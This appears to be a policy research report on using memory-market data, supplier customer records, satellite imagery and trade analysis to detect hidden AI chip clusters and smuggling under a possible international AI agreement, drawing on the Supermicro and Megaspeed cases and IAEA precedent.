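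Even smuggling on this scale would barely have affected memory prices. Making the memory for 660,000 H100s uses factory capacity that could otherwise produce about 320 PB of conventional DRAM, or 0.4% of two years' output at the 2026 level. At an elasticity of 0.5, that much extra demand would raise the price by 0.8%. The actual effect was probably smaller, because Nvidia could have sold many of the same chips, with the same memory, to other customers.

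### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the company's founders, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has reportedly moved to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment. Supermicro is not a defendant.

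Prosecutors allege that the scheme began around October 2023. A front company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment states that the front company couldn't have stored or used as many servers as it was buying. An inspector could likewise check whether a memory customer has anywhere to put the modules it orders. The indictment gives a definite figure for servers that reached China only for April and May 2025 ($510 million), so Epoch AI allows for a total between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion.

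Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of deceiving inspectors. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for a US Commerce Department officer who had come to check equipment that was already in China. Surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* describes how smugglers have reportedly changed the serial numbers stored in servers' software too. Serial numbers therefore help only if an inspector can read them from the hardware itself and compare them with the maker's list.

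Insiders can also make records unreliable. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

### The Megaspeed case

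Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the closest known parallel to buying inside a declared cloud business, although no court has found that it diverted any chips. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia found servers at Megaspeed's sites with the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. Some might have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't check. Epoch AI therefore puts the number that reached China at anywhere from zero to 50,000.

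Officials were suspicious before the press compared these figures. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after monitoring for possible chip diversion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The statement does not include what the monitoring found. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed together that same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

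In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying it without a licence. In the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with the authorities, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

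Hardware can be hard to follow across borders. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. They couldn't establish this from Singaporean documents alone, so they asked other countries for records. They also asked Supermicro for information, but its cooperation was limited, and American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests.

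In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence connected with the declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. In November, Malaysia's trade ministry began working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

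### What public records found

Researchers can also find smuggled chips without access to company files. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data from Southeast Asia to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese procurement documents showing that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It traced Megaspeed's owners through corporate records and found signs of possible links to China.

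A buyer can easily hide a few parts in a larger order. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that buyers often included restricted chips in contracts covering many products and used resellers not licensed to sell Nvidia products. One state research institute bought four A100s as part of a project to improve a communications management platform. Memory modules would be even easier to hide in such a contract, since almost every computer needs them and nobody restricts their sale.

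These findings include named buyers and dated shipments but cover few chips. At about $31,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain around 430 chips. Together with the 56 in the contracts, that is about 0.1% of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it would miss an AI server described simply as a computer. It considers its total almost certainly too low.

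### Did memory data play any part?

None of the published evidence on Supermicro, Megaspeed or the smaller chip cases uses memory prices, memory output or memory makers' customer records. The Commerce Department's monitoring could have included such data, but there is no public sign that it did. The data would probably have been of little use to investigators, because servers from a company like Supermicro usually arrive with their memory installed. The memory maker's customer is therefore a well-known server manufacturer that would be expected to buy large quantities.

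The nearest exception involved smuggled HBM. The American restrictions of December 2024 covered separate HBM stacks but not HBM already built into a chip. AI Frontiers reported that several Taiwanese companies exploited this gap by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that customers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis later judged that the trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. Market data helped in this case, but only as a check on companies already under suspicion. The revenues of a few intermediaries were more useful than the overall price or output of HBM, because a single unusual trade could visibly change them.

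### Is memory easier to hide than AI chips?

In several ways, memory should be easier to smuggle than AI chips. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, the chips have serial numbers, and Nvidia sometimes inspects large installations. American prosecutors can also charge chip smugglers. Hao Global, a Texan company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips probably reached China. Thousands of distributors sell server memory, mostly without export licences or on-site checks. Memory also costs less. At late-2026 prices, all the modules in an eight-chip server cost about $31,000, roughly as much as a single H100 in 2025.

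But a secret project also needs AI chips, network switches, power equipment and a building, and each purchase could expose it. If investigators had a 25% chance of noticing each of four separate purchases, they would have a 68% chance of noticing at least one. That assumes the chances are independent, which is optimistic. A front company that ordered complete servers would get the chips and memory together, and whoever failed to question the order would miss both.

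Memory records are most useful for detecting a project that makes or smuggles AI chips, because it then has to order 32 ordinary memory modules for every eight chips. A project can avoid placing that order by buying finished servers through a respectable company.

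## How much weight should an inspector give a market signal?

An unexplained rise in memory prices should barely change an inspector's mind about whether a hidden AI project exists. An unexplained order in a supplier's customer records is also far from proof, but it is a much better reason to investigate because it has fewer innocent explanations. Satellites can find data centres about fifty times smaller than the smallest project whose memory purchases would be likely to raise DRAM prices by 5%, so prices are a poor way to search for large sites. Customer records could be more useful, especially if a project spreads its chips over many small buildings.

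### A price alarm and a strange order

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 2% chance that a hidden project is buying memory this quarter. A price alarm sounds in 30% of quarters when such a project is buying and in 20% of quarters when none is. A search of suppliers' customer records finds an anomaly in 60% of quarters with a hidden project and in 2% of quarters without one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

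In 1,000 such quarters, 20 would have a hidden project and 980 would not.

| | Price alarm | Anomaly in customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in the 20 quarters with a hidden project | 6 | 12 |
| Signals in the 980 quarters without one | 196 | 20 |
| Chance of a hidden project after a signal | 3% | 38% |
| Chance of a hidden project if there is no signal | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The price alarm raises the chance of a hidden buildout only from 2% to 3%, because nearly all alarms occur in quarters without one. The anomaly in the records raises it to 38%. That justifies some investigation, but an inspector who accused someone after every such anomaly would be wrong more often than right.

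Bayes' rule gives the same results in a form that is easier to apply to new cases. The odds of a hidden project start at 2 to 98. The inspector multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the signal appears with a hidden project as without one. For the price alarm, the ratio is 1.5 (30 / 20), which raises the odds to 3 to 98. For the records, it is 30 (60 / 2), which raises the odds to 60 to 98.

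Even a ratio of 1.5 is generous for prices. With forecast errors of the size assumed earlier, an alarm that triggers when prices are 5% above the forecast would go off in 31% of quarters with no hidden purchase. A hidden purchase of 100,000 H100s that raised prices by 1% would increase the chance of an alarm to 34%, so an alarm would raise the inspector's estimate from 2% to only 2.2%. For a purchase of a million H100s that raised prices by 10%, an alarm would raise the estimate to only 4.4%.

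If both signals appear in the same quarter, multiplying by both ratios gives 48%. But this assumes that the innocent causes of the two signals are unrelated, and in a shortage they often aren't. Companies that fear running out of memory place unusual orders, and those orders also push up prices. The price alarm then adds little to what the inspector already knows from the records.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An anomaly in the records would raise one inspector's estimate from 10% to 77%, but another's from 0.2% to only 6%. American and Chinese inspectors might disagree that much about each other's governments. They would be more likely to agree on how often the test gives false alarms, since they could measure that together.

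### Repeated checks

False alarms accumulate even when each one is fairly unlikely. If a price alarm has a 20% chance of going off in a quarter with no hidden buildout, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 83%. For a test of customer records with a 2% chance of a false alarm each quarter, it is 15%.

An inspector could count price alarms and see whether they occurred in closer to 30% or 20% of quarters. But detecting 95% of hidden projects this way, with a 5% false alarm rate, would take about 200 quarters of data, or 50 years. With customer records, three quarters of data would be almost enough. At least one anomaly would turn up in 94% of cases with a hidden project and 6% of those without. These calculations treat each quarter as an independent test, which makes the records look more reliable than they are, because a front company with a convincing story may pass the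 same check every time.

Repeated alarms can also have a single cause. If prices stay above an old forecast for a year, the alarm sounds four times. An inspector who multiplied the odds by 1.5 each time would raise the estimate from 2% to 9%, although all four alarms might have occurred only because cloud companies bought more servers than expected.

Checking each customer separately creates a similar problem. Suppose suppliers have 1,000 customers and one is a front company. A test with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 20 innocent customers and have a 60% chance of flagging the front company, so a flagged customer would have only a 3% chance of being the front company. To get back to 38%, the test would need to flag no more than one innocent customer in 1,000. An inspector could get closer to that rate by requiring several warning signs together, such as a sudden increase in orders,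 no known data centre and a deposit from another company.

### Methods that can find smaller projects

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable by outsiders, mainly from satellite images, if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to detect.

The difference is mostly due to cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, which requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower on such a small building looks strange, because just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

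The table compares these visible signs with the memory each site would need. The price effects are calculated for a project that buys all its memory in one quarter, assuming a combined elasticity of 0.5.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | 64 GB server modules | Effect on DRAM price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | Very large cooling plant, electrical substation | 400,000 | +1% |
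| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 40,000 | +0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | 4,000 | +0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 400 | +0.001% |

The evidence for the 10,000 limit is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

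Deliberate concealment makes detection less reliable at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory. An underwater site would be easiest to notice during construction, partly because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables.

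If the same is true on land, satellite analysts could use the date of a suspicious memory order to choose which months of images to look at again, because a project would normally order its servers while the building was going up or soon afterwards.

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, but many businesses use power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, besides smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A hidden project could also generate its own electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre. They rate power monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more.

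Whistleblowers can expose a project of any size if enough people know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. A large cluster also needs technicians. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures cited by Teague and colleagues. However, a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and AI may reduce the number of people it needs.

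A purchasing manager at a front company could provide more conclusive evidence than any analysis of its orders, and a financial reward could encourage them to talk. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a 2016 case in which three people received $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds.

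Inspectors can determine whether a building contains AI chips, but they first need to know which building to visit. They may be able to get an address from a memory order, but they can't get one from a price rise.

Prices and total output have one advantage over satellites, because dividing a project among small sites doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Splitting 500,000 H100s among 100 sites of 5,000 would bring each site below the size that satellites reliably detect. A state hiding that many chips would have good reason to split them up, so an inspector shouldn't ignore a large unexplained change in the totals just because satellite images show nothing.

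### Should inspectors track chips or look for data centres?

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on AI chips because small data centres are too easy to hide. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly the power used by 5,500 American homes. Developers are learning to train a single model across distant sites, so twenty such clusters might do the work of one with 100,000 chips. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a government could afford it.

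They also point out that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. They cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than 20% of data-centre power use in 2024. Inspecting every large site would waste effort and could expose classified government networks. But fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

The case for looking for data centres is strongest for chips that companies have already sold, because satellites can photograph a building even when sales records for the chips inside are missing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding these older chips. Smuggled chips may not appear in sales records, and governments may stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise consider hidden facilities the hardest part of the problem.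 They estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search of ownership records, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking new chips and searching for existing ones. The disagreement is about which method should get most of the money and political effort. For an agreement between rival states, their case for tracking new chips seems stronger, because every year that untracked chips leave the factories makes the later search harder. But tracking cannot make up for a poor search for existing chips when the agreement begins.

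If suppliers shared exact figures for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the data would help chip trackers check whether designers had declared all their production. Records of server memory would provide a second way to detect chips that escaped tracking.

Server memory orders could give inspectors the addresses of data centres, especially those too small to recognise in satellite images. But most of those addresses would belong to ordinary data centres, the same objection Scher and Thiergart raise to inspecting data centres in general. Current memory data would also be little help in finding a site equipped years earlier.

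### How nuclear inspectors use trade data

The IAEA has searched trade records for hidden nuclear programmes for over two decades, and its experience shows that such records are useful but easy to misunderstand. Tarvainen, then head of the IAEA's nuclear trade analysis unit, writes in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that the agency had noticed weak signs of Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme before the programme became public in December 2003, but could not tell whether they were important. Some governments had also been following signs of undeclared activity for some time.

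The IAEA set up the unit in November 2004 to gather information about procurement networks in one place. In 2006 it began asking governments and companies for information, including about exports that authorities had blocked and enquiries that companies had turned down. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20 states. An enquiry that leads to no sale doesn't appear in trade statistics, but it can show what a buyer wants.

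An AI inspectorate could ask memory makers to report suspicious orders. If Samsung refused an order because the buyer would not name the end user, and the buyer then tried Micron, the two companies' reports together would give more reason for suspicion than either alone. In a shortage, though, suppliers turn away many legitimate buyers, so the inspectorate would need to know why a supplier refused an order.

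In *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, Mead describes how analysts now compare a state's declarations with public trade databases and other sources. They check whether quantities, dates, names and addresses agree, and look for important outliers. If something looks wrong, the IAEA can question the state or carry out an inspection. Marinova (2014), in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*, values trade and industry information as an independent check on whether a state's account is consistent.

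Tarvainen and Mead both describe looking at who bought what, which is closer to examining suppliers' customer records than to watching the DRAM market. Neither mentions prices. Mead writes that analysts investigate goods with many uses, such as lasers and carbon fibre, case by case. Server memory would need the same treatment, but it has far more buyers.

Iraq is an example of what investigators can do with fuller access. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and an IAEA team spent years piecing together the programme's history. According to *Preventing Illegal Exports*, the team systematically compared Iraq's own account of its purchases with records from suppliers, trade sources and intelligence agencies. But the team already knew about the programme and was investigating a defeated country. An AI inspector would start with much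 less knowledge and access.

When Tarvainen wrote, states shared procurement information with the IAEA voluntarily. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 countries that coordinate their export rules, did not regularly tell the IAEA which exports its members had refused. Governments sometimes knew little about what passed through their own free-trade zones. IAEA officials had proposed that the agency's board ask all member states for such information, still voluntarily, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendations. Memory makers may be just as reluctant to share information, so an AI agreement should require them to report from the start.

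### How an agreement would change the market

If an agreement stopped the construction of AI data centres, a secret order for HBM would be much easier to notice. Suppose legitimate demand fell from the current 1 EB a quarter to 20 PB, mostly for repairs and replacements. The 8 PB of HBM in 100,000 H100s would then equal 40% of a quarter's legitimate demand, compared with 0.8% now.

A strange HBM order would also have fewer innocent explanations. If the false alarm rate in the illustrative example fell from 2% to 0.5%, an anomaly would raise the estimated chance of a hidden project to 71%.

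Not every agreement would have this effect. The system Barnett describes would still let companies install new chips in monitored data centres and run existing AI models on them. If they kept expanding for that purpose, HBM demand might hardly fall, and a secret order would be as hard to notice as before.

If construction stopped suddenly, unused HBM would be an immediate danger. At the current rate of production, about 600 PB of HBM is delivered in the eight weeks between packaging and sale, enough for more than 7 million H100s. Much of this would be left in warehouses and half-finished products. Inspectors would have to count and seal it quickly, because a project that took HBM from these stocks would not need to order any.

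Purchases of conventional DRAM would become easier to hide. Memory makers would have to find other customers for the nearly 20% of DRAM capacity that AI now uses, and prices would probably fall sharply. The server memory for 100,000 H100s would use little more than 1% of that capacity, and suppliers with unsold stock would welcome the order.

Existing contracts could also cause false alarms. If an agreement stopped Micron's take-or-pay customers from building data centres, they might take the memory and resell it. Companies that had never sold memory before would then be selling large quantities of server modules, which an inspector would otherwise treat as suspicious. The agreement could require these companies to report such sales, or it could cancel the contracts and compensate the suppliers.

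Market signals would also be hard to interpret in the months before an agreement. Governments that expected a ban might rush to buy memory, as Chinese companies did before the American HBM restrictions of 2024. Prices would rise while the purchases were still legal, then fall once the rules took effect. If inspectors treated the rush as normal demand, they would set their alarm thresholds too high and overlook the stockpiles. They should ask suppliers for several years of earlier records and use a period before the negotiations as the baseline.

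### From a signal to an inspection

The inspectorate should decide what counts as an alarm before it sees the data. Otherwise, analysts can almost always find something unusual. If they watched 20 unrelated memory prices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would trigger one 64% of the time. Fixed rules would also make it harder for a government to demand an investigation of a rival whenever prices rose. The inspectorate could tell all members how the test works but keep the exact thresholds secret, so buyers could not stay just below them.

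It should then try the rules on data from 2025 and 2026, when no AI agreement was in force and every alarm therefore counts as false. Even the 20% threshold, which should give a false alarm only about once in 11 years, would have given two in a row, in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Forecast errors in a boom are larger than a bell curve implies and tend to come in runs.

Two years of data are not enough to set a price threshold, and a rule that fits this boom may fail in the next slump. The inspectorate should also test the rule on the boom of 2017 and 2018, the fall in prices that followed, and the fire at SK Hynix's Wuxi plant in 2013. Customer records allow a better test because there are many customers. To be 95% confident that a test's false alarm rate is below 2%, the inspectorate would need about 150 independent innocent cases with no alarms.

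These tests would show how often the rules raise false alarms but not how often they find real projects. To estimate that, one team could add invented purchases, disguised through front companies and split orders, to a copy of suppliers' records, and another team could try to find them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends similar exercises in which one side looks for ways to evade detection.

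A price alarm should lead only to an earlier look at suppliers' records. The inspectorate would not have to contact anyone outside the reporting system, so a false alarm would do little harm. If the records contain nothing unusual, the inspectorate should take no further action.

Inspectors should ask about an anomaly in the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with a request for clarification when evidence is ambiguous, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. For the logistics company that suddenly ordered 160,000 server modules, inspectors could ask for the name of the end user, proof of delivery and the source of the deposit.

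The buyer's answer should also change the inspector's estimate. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of innocent buyers can provide convincing documents and 20% of hidden projects can forge them. A convincing answer would then lower the chance of a hidden project from 38% to 13%, while a poor one would raise it from 38% to 71%.

If the answer is poor, auditors should compare the supplier's records with the buyer's and count the modules in storage. If modules are missing, or are in servers at an undeclared site, the inspectorate should ask to visit. Satellite images and electricity records can help it choose which building to inspect, and inspectors could use the serial numbers of modules found there to check whether they came from the suspicious order.

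Harsher measures need much stronger evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers shutting down some or all of a country's AI clusters during an investigation, but only in extreme cases, because of the cost. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows military strikes as a last resort. No government should take such steps based on memory data alone, since a 71% chance of a hidden project leaves a 29% chance of attacking or punishing someone for an innocent purchase.

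The inspectorate should record how each case ends, including those with innocent explanations. After a few hundred queries, it would know how often a strange order comes from a new cloud business, a speculator or a clerical error. It could then replace the invented 2% in the example with a measured false alarm rate and adjust its thresholds at a fixed annual review.
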